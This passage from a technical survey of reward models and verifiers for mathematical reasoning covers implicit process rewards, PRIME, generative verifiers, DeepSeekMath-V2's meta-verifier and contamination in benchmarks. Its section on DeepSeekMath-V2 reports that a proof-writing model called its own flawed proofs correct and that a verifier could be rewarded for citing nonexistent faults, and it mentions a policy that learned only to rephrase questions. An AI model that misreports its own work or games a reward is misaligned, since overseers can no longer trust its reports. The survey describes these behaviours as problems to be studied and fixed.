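The base model can matter more than any of these choices. Li and Li trained two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with the same ranking loss and data. When the resulting reward models chose among 128 solutions from the Mistral policy, accuracy on MATH was 33.2% with the plain version and 47.6% with the instruction-tuned version. With their standard base model, switching from cross-entropy to the better ranking loss added 2.6 points for the same policy.

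## Getting step rewards from outcome labels

Human step labels take expert time and rollout labels take a lot of computation, so several groups have tried to get step scores from labels on whole solutions alone. The simplest way is to train an outcome reward model to predict the final label from every point in a solution. At each point, the best prediction is the fraction of solutions passing through it that turn out correct, which is the probability that rollouts estimate. *FreePRM* (2025) describes an earlier method, OVM, that fits this prediction with squared error. *AutoPSV* (2024) converts such scores into step labels, marking the first error where the score falls by more than a set proportion.

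Zheng and colleagues call all methods without step labels implicit process reward models. More narrowly, the term means models that compute reward from the probabilities two language models assign to the same text.

### Splitting the log-ratio into steps

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, start from the implicit reward that DPO gives to a whole solution. A language model's probability for a solution is the product of its probabilities for the steps, so the reward is a sum over steps:

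$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_θ is the reward model, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, y_t is step t and y_<t are the steps before it. Training applies an ordinary outcome loss to the total, such as cross-entropy on σ(r(y)) or the DPO loss on pairs. After training, each r_t serves as the reward for its step. If the reward model gives a step a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01, then with β = 0.05 the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or 0.035. If training had halved the step's probability instead, the reward would be −0.035.

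A loss on the total does not determine how to divide that total among the steps. The division has to come from comparing solutions that share steps. Solutions A and B to the fraction problem differ only in their last two steps, so comparing them doesn't show whether the fault in B lies in 5x = 6x − 7 or in the x = 7 that follows from it.

### What the partial sum measures

Let q_t be the sum of the rewards up to step t. Yuan, Li and colleagues prove that

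$$q_t=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over complete solutions that the reference model would write from that point. The derivation has four steps:

1. By definition, the exponential of r(y)/β is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).
2. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the steps so far and a ratio for the remaining steps.
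3. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the second ratio equals 1. Each continuation's weight π_ref cancels the denominator, which leaves the sum of π_θ over all continuations.
4. Only the ratio for the steps so far remains, and β times its logarithm is q_t.

Suppose a solution begins with the step above, whose ratio is 2, and can then end in one of two ways. The reference model gives these endings probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The ratios for the two complete solutions are therefore 2 × 0.9/0.6 = 3 and 2 × 0.1/0.4 = 0.5. Their average under the reference model is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2, which equals the step's ratio, as the identity requires.

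The two solutions have rewards of 0.055 and −0.035, with an ordinary average of 0.019. The partial sum, 0.035, lies between that average and the maximum, as the entropy-regularised label described earlier lies between soft and hard rollout labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues argue that their score therefore avoids the underestimates of soft labels and the overestimates of hard ones.

That argument assumes the rewards are already accurate. The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It averages the model's own rewards, whereas rollouts check real answers, so the partial sum can predict correctness only as well as r(y) does.

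The identity also limits the average reward of correct solutions. Before the first step the partial sum is zero, so the ratios of all complete solutions average 1. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the ratios of its correct solutions can average at most 2, and their rewards at most 0.035. For a problem it solves once in 100 attempts, the average reward can be at most 0.23. A fixed threshold for accepting solutions would therefore treat easy and hard problems differently.

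### Results against rollout labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems from UltraInteract. They trained two baselines on the same solutions, one with *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout method and one with the method from *AutoPSV*. They then used each reward model to choose among solutions that three policies generated for 500 MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. The last column averages the results for 4, 16 and 64 samples.

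| Reward model | Mistral 7B, best of 64 | Llama 8B, best of 64 | Llama 70B, best of 64 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one answer) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% | – |
| Rollout labels | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 47.8% |
| Labels from an outcome model | 22.2% | 52.2% | 62.4% | 45.7% |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% | 50.4% |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0% | 55.2% | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% | 48.4% |
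| Implicit, KTO | 18.6% | 50.8% | 67.2% | 45.7% |

The DPO version beat the rollout-trained model by 2.6 points on average. The paper says all four versions outperform the baselines, but the KTO version did worse than the rollout-trained model. On their own, the KTO and cross-entropy versions also scored below majority voting, although the cross-entropy version was the best of the four when its scores were used to weight the votes.

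The saving in computation is much larger than the gain in accuracy. Collecting data and training took 38.8 times as much computation for the rollout model as for the cross-entropy version. However, scoring with the cross-entropy version takes more computation, because two models have to read each solution. This raised the total GPU time for best-of-N by about half with the 7-billion-parameter policy and by a tenth with the 70-billion-parameter one.

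Before any reward training, using the Llama model's log-probabilities as step scores already gave an average accuracy of 45.8%. Training with DPO added 4.6 points, and training on rollout labels added 2.0. Dropping the reference model when scoring did not hurt the DPO version. Without the reference model, the score is a plain log-probability, and the partial sum no longer averages over continuations that a sensible model would write. The good results therefore probably don't depend on interpreting the partial sum as an expected outcome.

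Yuan, Li and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on rollout step labels, which left its average almost unchanged, at 50.1%. They caution that noisy labels or a poor choice of algorithm could explain this. In all these tests, the reward models select among finished solutions, so the results show only indirectly whether the step rewards identify errors.

### Updating the reward model during training

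A reinforcement learning run on problems with known answers already produces outcome labels for the policy's solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use them to keep training an implicit reward model alongside the policy, partly as a defence against over-optimisation. Their method, PRIME, starts both models from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and repeats this loop:

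1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A fixed check marks each solution, by answer match in mathematics and by the share of tests passed in code. A filter keeps problems of medium difficulty.
3. The reward model gives every token a log-ratio reward, then learns from the check's results through cross-entropy.
4. The algorithm combines both kinds of reward and updates the policy.

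For token t of solution i, out of K solutions to the same problem, the combined signal is

$$A_t^i=\sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{\,s-t}\big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-b_i\big]+r_o(y^i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_o(y^j)$$

Here r_φ is the implicit token reward, b_i is its average over the other solutions, r_o is the result of the check and γ discounts later rewards. If one solution in four is right, the outcome part is +1 for every token in the correct solution and −0.33 for every token in the other three. Only the implicit part varies between tokens in the same solution.

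After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and code tests, compared with 36.9% for the same training with outcome rewards alone. The gap was 5.0 points on MATH (78.2% against 73.2%) but only 0.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (27.5% against 26.7%). PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the outcome-only run's training reward, though each step takes extra computation to run and train the reward model. The paper's headline gain of 15.1 points is the difference between the starting model (28.8%) and PRIME after 592 steps (43.9%), so it includes improvement that outcome rewards alone would have brought.

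Cui and colleagues also added the implicit rewards to three other reinforcement learning algorithms, which raised each one's average score by 1.7 to 3.6 points. Starting the reward model from the same initial model as the policy worked better than first training it on 500,000 extra solutions. When they skipped fine-tuning and began from a base model, the policy improved quickly but levelled off after about 50 training steps, possibly because its solutions became less varied.

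### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with models that use the usual scalar head, an output layer that scores the network's internal representation of the answer. Both kinds of model started from the same network and used the same training pairs and Bradley-Terry loss.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model does not have to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them, which rules out one suspected weakness of implicit rewards. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, against 98.0% for the scalar head, yet it could not write a single valid route. The results of Yuan, Li and colleagues fit this, since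 DPO training gave them their best reward model while that model's own accuracy at solving MATH problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8%.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to individual tokens. They first assume that the network's representations stay fixed and only the last layer learns. With a scalar head, training on a correct answer y⁺ and an incorrect answer y⁻ changes the score of a new answer in proportion to

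$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{y^+}-h_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

where h is the representation of a problem together with an answer. The new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to that of the correct answer, whatever words it uses. The matching formula for implicit rewards compares the answers token by token, and its terms can change sign when the tokens differ. Making "so x = 14" more likely can make "hence x = 14" less likely, because the two openings compete for probability.

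The extreme case is a one-token answer. Each token has its own output vector, and training on a pair changes only the vectors of the two tokens in it. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their relative probabilities, so their implicit rewards are equal and the model can rank them no better than chance. A scalar head can still rank them if the representations separate good answers from bad.

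The experiments trained the whole network. A small test used four hand-written answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and training favoured the answers that agreed. On paraphrases of these answers, the scalar head was right every time, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time, so the implicit model had learned to prefer the wrong answers. The main experiment used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

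| Training data | Test | Scalar head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

When the wording changed, the scalar head scored 6 points higher than the implicit model after chat training and 47 points higher after mathematics training. The 47-point gap is harder to interpret because the correct and incorrect solutions in the RewardBench pairs, which Razin and colleagues count as a change of wording, have different authors, so a model could score well by recognising style. When the subject changed, the implicit model scored 10 points higher after chat training, and neither model did much better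 than guessing after mathematics training.

### Where the findings conflict

The two lines of work disagree about how well log-ratio rewards handle unfamiliar wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues trained their reward models on solutions from one Llama model, and the DPO version also chose well among solutions from a Mistral model. Razin and colleagues would expect it to do worse on another model's solutions. However, best-of-N compares solutions from the same model, which probably differ less in style than the two answers in a RewardBench pair.

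Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of baseline. Yuan, Li and colleagues compared implicit rewards with models trained on step labels from rollouts and from an outcome model, but not with a scalar head trained on the same outcome labels. Razin and colleagues did compare them with such a head, but scored only whole answers, so their results don't show whether it would score single steps better than implicit rewards do.

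PRIME avoids most of the problem by training its reward model on solutions in the current policy's wording, and it keeps a fixed check as part of the reward. It can therefore produce gains even if its reward model performs poorly on reworded solutions. An implicit reward model that stays fixed and scores solutions from many sources lacks this protection.

### Whether outcome labels are enough in theory

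Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much information outcome labels lose. They take a fixed set of n solutions with only a total reward for each, and choose the step-reward function whose sums best fit the totals by least squares. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the expected total reward that this function predicts for any policy π is bounded, up to a constant factor, by

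$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

J is the true expected total, H is the number of steps, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be exactly right. C(π), which expresses the coverage assumption, is the largest ratio between the probability that π reaches a given situation and takes a given step there and the same probability under the policy that produced the data. If π takes a step that the data could never contain, C(π) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

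Learning from outcome labels requires the data to cover only single steps, which is surprising because labels on totals seem to require coverage of whole solutions. Suppose π is twice as likely as the data's policy to take the right step at each of 20 points. The factor for the whole sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million, but C(π) can be as low as 2 if different routes lead to the same situations. Learning from step rewards also requires coverage of single steps in the worst case, so outcome labels are no harder to learn from, apart from factors that grow polynomially with H.

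Language models usually lack this advantage. Their situation is all the text so far, so solutions that diverge never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. The comparison with step labels still holds, but both guarantees may need an impractical amount of data. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, so it does not apply to PRIME.

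A second theorem supports using differences as step rewards. It shows that rewarding each step by its advantage under any policy leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewarding steps by their chance of success can instead produce a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure when their policy learned only to rephrase the question.

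Neither theorem guarantees that the learned rewards will identify a faulty step. If one step's reward is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel in the total, so training on totals provides no signal to correct them.

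## Training a verifier that writes out its reasoning

The reward models described so far produce a score as soon as they have read a solution or a step. A generative verifier first writes an assessment of the solution and then gives a verdict, "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Writing the assessment lets the verifier do intermediate work, such as redoing a calculation, before it gives the verdict.

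*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference on a grade-school problem. A man cancels a $60 cable package, then pays $10 for one streaming service and buys a bundle of two others at 20% off their normal price of $10 each. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 and gets the wrong saving. An ordinary outcome reward model scored this solution 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the bundle price as $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

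### The loss and the score

Training uses next-token prediction, the standard loss for language models. For a solution y to problem x, let v be an assessment of T tokens and z the right verdict. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{verify}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(v_t\mid x,y,v_{<t})\;-\;\log p_\theta(z\mid x,y,v)$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues add the same kind of loss on correct solutions, weighted by λ, so the model also learns to write solutions. The added loss improved verification on every task they tried, but too much of it made verification worse.

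Without an assessment, only the last term remains. If "Yes" and "No" take nearly all the probability, that term is the cross-entropy loss of an outcome reward model, except that the verifier outputs a word instead of a number. In the experiments, a verifier trained this way did about as well as an ordinary outcome reward model or slightly better, and adding assessments produced larger gains.

An assessment can be hundreds of tokens long, while the verdict is a single token, so the loss mostly trains the model to imitate assessments. The known label matters mainly at an earlier step, when it is used to select which assessments enter the training data.

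At test time the verifier samples K assessments and averages the results:

$$r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v^{(k)})}{p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v^{(k)})+p_\theta(\text{No}\mid x,y,v^{(k)})}$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues use the plain probability of "Yes" with K = 32. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) adds the division, which removes the effect of probability given to other tokens.

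Suppose the verifier assesses solution B to the fraction problem four times. It catches the error in step 4 three times, giving scores of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and misses it once, giving 0.94. The average is 0.26. If solution A gets 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and one false alarm of 0.20, its average is 0.77. The averages rank A above B, but a single assessment of each could have ranked B first, with 0.94 against 0.20.

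### Filtering the assessments

A language model usually writes the assessments used to train the verifier, and a filter keeps those whose verdict matches the known label. This filter is weak because a guess passes half the time. If the model finds the real fault in 40% of wrong solutions and guesses on the others, the filter keeps 70% of its assessments of wrong solutions, and 43% of those kept are guesses.

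Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues therefore gave the model a reference solution while it wrote its assessments, but left the reference out of the training examples. Verifiers trained on these assessments did considerably better. Using several assessments per solution also helped, perhaps because their mistakes differ.

A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to verify solutions to grade-school problems from examples in which Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the assessments. When it chose among Gemini's solutions, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%. On the harder MATH problems, it matched an ordinary outcome reward model's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. In best-of-32 on other tests, it beat that model by 0.5 points on elementary mathematics (91.1% to 90.6%) and by 3.5 points on abstract algebra (53.5% to 50.0%).

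Step labels allow a stricter filter. Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering, assess solutions from PRM800K. They kept an assessment only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. Random guesses on a nine-step solution would pass once in 512 attempts on average, but an assessment that calls every step correct still passes when the solution has no errors. This filter kept 65,000 assessments, compared with 128,000 for a filter on final answers alone, but training on the smaller set produced a much better verifier for beam search.

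### Checking individual steps

The main version of Khalifa and colleagues' verifier, ThinkPRM, was trained on only 1,000 of these assessments, which cover about 8,000 step labels. They also trained the same base models as ordinary process reward models on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM scored up to 8 F1 points higher on *ProcessBench*. The paper also reports leads of 8 points on 86 physics questions (about 7 questions) and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems (about 9 problems), though neither subject was in the training data. A controlled comparison of generative and ordinary reward models over 14 subjects, described later, is a better test.

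*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds code to the verifier's written reasoning. For each step, the verifier writes an assessment and a short Python script, runs the script, and reads the output before giving its verdict. For the faulty step 5x = 6x − 7, a script could expand 2(3x − 7) and print 6x − 14.

The step labels come from rollouts on MATH problems. A step is labelled correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. This relative rule gave a *ProcessBench* F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. QwQ-32B, a later version of the model that Khalifa and colleagues used, wrote the assessments and scripts. A consensus filter like the one described earlier removed about 51% of the solutions, leaving 23,000 examples.

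The table shows what each part adds to the 7-billion-parameter verifier. All rows except the first average eight samples.

| What the verifier writes before its verdict | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code that it does not run | 64.2 |
| Code that it runs | 69.6 |
| Assessment in words | 78.8 |
| Assessment, and code that it runs | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written assessment, and running code adds 1.7 points. Averaging also matters, since the full verifier scored 75.2 with a single sample.

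The scores that Khalifa and colleagues report for ThinkPRM are not comparable with these. They report an F1 of 87.3 for their 14-billion-parameter model on the OlympiadBench part of *ProcessBench*, but a later comparison by Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, gives it 53.9. Random guessing scores 39.1 on the scale used for the first figure, so that figure probably measures only whether the verifier correctly judged the whole solution as right or wrong, not whether it located the first error.

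### Rewarding right verdicts

Fine-tuning a verifier on another model's assessments trains it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own assessments and is rewarded when its verdict is correct, so training can favour ways of checking that don't appear in the other model's assessments.

Fan and colleagues train a verifier that writes its reasoning, a label for each step and an overall verdict. The reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if not, regardless of the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the *ProcessBench* F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, from 60.3 to 85.2. The F1 of a version without long reasoning rose from 63.8 to 77.7.

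The step labels improve because checking steps is often the best way to reach the right verdict. Fan and colleagues express this as a bound on the information, in bits, that the written reasoning v contains about the true step labels Y:

$$I(v;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

D is the true verdict on the whole solution, R is the network's internal representation before it starts writing, and e is the verifier's error rate. H measures uncertainty, and H_b(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. Suppose that before the reasoning, the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit), the verifier errs 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The bound does not guarantee that the verifier labels the steps correctly. It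 also weakens when steps and outcomes are loosely linked, and average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points on tasks where agents use tools.

Fan and colleagues used outcome labels to train an implicit reward model, the log-ratio kind described in the previous section, from the same non-reasoning 4-billion-parameter model. It scored 26.7 with the 3,200 solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. Both scores are below the 63.8 that the model reached before this training, when it was only prompted to check the steps.

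### A verifier for proofs

Shao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the proof grader in DeepSeekMath-V2. For its training data, they collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked experts to grade a sample. The verifier writes an analysis and a grade s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and earns

$$R_{score}=1-|s'-s|$$

where s is the expert's grade. Giving 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earns 0.5.

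Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right grade, even if it names a fault that does not exist. Experts therefore graded some of the analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the named faults are real and justify the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy. Because the meta-verifier was also used in the reward, part of the rise may come from analyses that score higher without being more accurate.

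A third model, the proof writer, learns from both. It writes a proof and then grades its own work, and earns

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{score}(s',s)\,R_{meta}$$

The symbol s now stands for the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ for the writer's own grade, and R_meta for the meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis. The table shows the case where R_meta is 1.

| Verifier's grade | Writer's own grade | Reward |
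|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The proof-writing model receives a higher reward when it reports a flaw in its proof than when it leaves the flaw unreported, and a higher reward still when it fixes the flaw. Before this change, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

As the writer improves, its errors get harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. The team automated the grading with the following procedure:

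1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest grade survive, the proof gets that grade.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped.

The procedure works because confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. It replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its grades agreed well with experts' grades in spot checks.

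Besides its Putnam result, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as marked by experts. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole works, but it does not show how much of the success is due to the meta-verifier rather than the large base model or the search. For each problem, the search starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision, and it can continue for 16 rounds.

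### Merging specialist verifiers

Training one verifier for several subjects can weaken it in each. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to choose the better of two answers. After reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the model got 96.4% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs right. This fell to 94.0% when code was added to the training data, and to 92.6% when safety was added as well.

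Their alternative is to train a separate specialist for each subject by reinforcement learning, then combine the three in one student model. The student writes its own assessments, and the specialist for that subject scores every token by

$$a_t=\log\frac{q(v_t)}{p(v_t)}$$

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p the student's. A token with probability 0.4 under the specialist and 0.1 under the student gets +1.39, so training makes it more likely. This gives a signal at every token, whereas a reward for the verdict gives one per assessment. Mathematics produced 63% of the tokens, so the method reweights the subjects to count equally. Without that, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety.

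Over 16 test sets, the merged verifier averaged 76.1%, against 72.7% for a verifier trained by reinforcement learning on the mixed data. With a different base model, the scores were 75.4% and 71.5%. The specialists, each tested on its own subject, averaged 75.1% with the first base model and 77.4% with the second. The merged verifier scored lower than the specialists with the second base model, so merging does not always preserve everything they learned.

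Outside the three training subjects, the merged verifier beat the one from mixed training on chat (61.0% to 58.1%) and on picking the best of several pieces of creative or professional writing. It did worse at choosing between two pieces of creative writing (65.0% to 67.7%).

### Cost against accuracy

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compare generative verifiers with majority voting at equal compute. If one model writes S solutions and V assessments of each, and an assessment is c times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

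$$C=S(1+cV)$$

When each assessment takes twice the compute of a solution (c = 2), as with their fine-tuned verifiers, generating 32 solutions and assessing each 32 times takes as much compute as generating 2,080 solutions. Comparisons at an equal number of solutions leave out the compute used for assessments. Their Llama 3.1 8B verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most five of their 128 MATH problems.

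The gain was much larger on the hardest problems, with up to 30% more solved than by voting over the same number of solutions. When the budget is large enough to make a verifier worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of assessments. Zhao and colleagues also find that voting works better on a small budget and their verifier on a large one. Voting cannot be used for proofs, so this comparison has little bearing on DeepSeekMath-V2.

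### How much comes from the base model

ThinkPRM, GenPRM and the best verifier from Fan and colleagues all start from models already trained to reason at length about mathematics. A model can learn little new mathematics from a thousand assessments, so fine-tuning may mainly make existing ability usable. Khalifa and colleagues' results before and after fine-tuning support this. The table gives whole-solution F1 on OlympiadBench problems, with the share of unusable outputs, such as endless loops or missing verdicts, in brackets.

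| Base model | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) |

The smallest model improved most, largely because it began to finish its assessments and state a verdict. Rewording the prompt to ask for the first wrong step also helped, even without training. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 77.7 and QwQ-32B-Preview's to 65.4. These increases are about a third of the 14-billion-parameter model's gain from fine-tuning and two thirds of QwQ-32B-Preview's.

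Even with eight samples each, the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of GenPRM scored 80.5 and 82.6 on *ProcessBench*, below the 83.7 that their teacher, QwQ-32B, scored with only a prompt. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 without any verifier training, higher than every trained verifier.

The objective still matters, because it determines whether the verifier can use the base model's knowledge. With a single written assessment, Zhao and colleagues' verifier scored 15 points higher than a model trained on the same data to give only a verdict. Training can also improve on prompting. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' fine-tuned Gemma verifiers beat Gemini 1.0 Pro used as a judge, although Gemini is the more capable model and generated the assessments they were trained on. This is probably due in part to the reference solutions,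 which Gemini had when generating those assessments but not when judging.

If much of a generative verifier's ability comes from its base model, it may be least reliable on problems that the base model cannot solve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) cites three studies in which models that were better at solving problems were also better at verifying solutions. Khalifa and colleagues also saw prompted models solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the given solution, an approach that works only when the model can find the answer itself.

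## Testing on harder problems and unfamiliar solutions

A reward model may judge solutions to a test problem well because its training taught it to check reasoning, because its base model could already solve the problem, or because the problem was in its training data. A test of generalisation has to distinguish between these explanations. It also has to specify what is new, because four things can change even within mathematics.

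| What changes | How to hold it out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The problem, at a similar level | Keep whole problems out of training, with all their solutions | The base model has seen the problem elsewhere |
| The difficulty | Train on easier levels and test on harder ones | The base model already handles the harder levels |
| The writer of the solution | Leave out every solution by at least one policy | Policies from the same family write alike |
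| The style of reasoning | Rewrite the test solutions, for example as continuous prose, and keep their labels | The rewriting alters the mathematics |

Many tests change several factors at once, such as the difficulty of the problems and the policy (the model that writes the solutions), which makes a low score hard to interpret. One remedy is to measure the reward model's accuracy separately on solutions from familiar and unfamiliar policies, using problems of both familiar and unfamiliar difficulty. If accuracy falls only when the policy changes, the reward model has probably learned one policy's habits. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concludes that most reward models generalise poorly, especially those that output only a score. Their performance can drop significantly when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

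### Contamination and strong base models

Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. A reward model that has memorised the answer to the fraction problem, 14, can reject solution B without checking any algebra. Requiring the model to locate the first error gives some protection, because the answer alone doesn't show that B went wrong at step 4.

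Anyone who tests a PRM800K-trained reward model on the full official MATH test set is testing it mostly on its own training problems, because PRM800K includes all but 500 of the 5,000 test problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues removed the problems that appear in *ProcessBench* from PRM800K before training their own reward model on it.

Test problems can also leak into the base model's pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues used string matching to remove MATH problems from a mathematics dataset used in pretraining, but they warn that reworded copies could have been missed. They expect any contamination to help all the methods they compared about equally. That is reasonable for two reward models built on the same base model, but less convincing for majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model and so can't benefit from what one has memorised.

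A strong base model can also make a reward model appear to generalise, even without a leak. If the base model can already find errors in olympiad solutions, a reward model built from it may pass an olympiad test after training on grade-school problems, even if that training taught it nothing about olympiad mathematics. Testing the base model as a judge before training shows how much of the score it could already achieve.

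### Fresh problems at a similar level

Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among solutions written by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4. They used 1,860 solutions per problem on the 500 held-out MATH problems, and 100 per question on recent exams that appeared after the pretraining data had been compiled, including AP exams (university-level exams for American secondary-school students) and AMC mathematics competitions.

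| Test | Questions | Majority voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 69.6% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All four exams | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model scored highest on every test, and contamination cannot explain the exam results. It beat voting by about 27 questions on the exams, but about 17 of those came from the AMC competitions, which most resemble MATH. On the three AP exams together, it got 126 questions right, compared with 116 for voting. The outcome reward model did worse than voting on all three AP exams, so its training helped only on competition problems.

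The outcome model's training set was also about ten times larger than the process model's, PRM800K, which active selection had filled with convincing wrong solutions. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model to label data for smaller ones. They trained one small model on step labels, one on the large model's verdicts on whole solutions, and one on whether final answers were correct, using the same solutions for all three. The model trained on step labels was best at selecting from 500 solutions at every amount of training data. The large model's verdicts worked better than final answers, probably because final-answer labels reward faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. In the same set-up, they estimated that training mainly on convincing wrong solutions was 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen solutions.

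The comparison between kinds of label is still useful, but the accuracy figures are out of date. In the 2025 experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues described earlier, Llama 3.3 70B's first answers to similar problems were about as accurate as the answers the 2023 system got by using a reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

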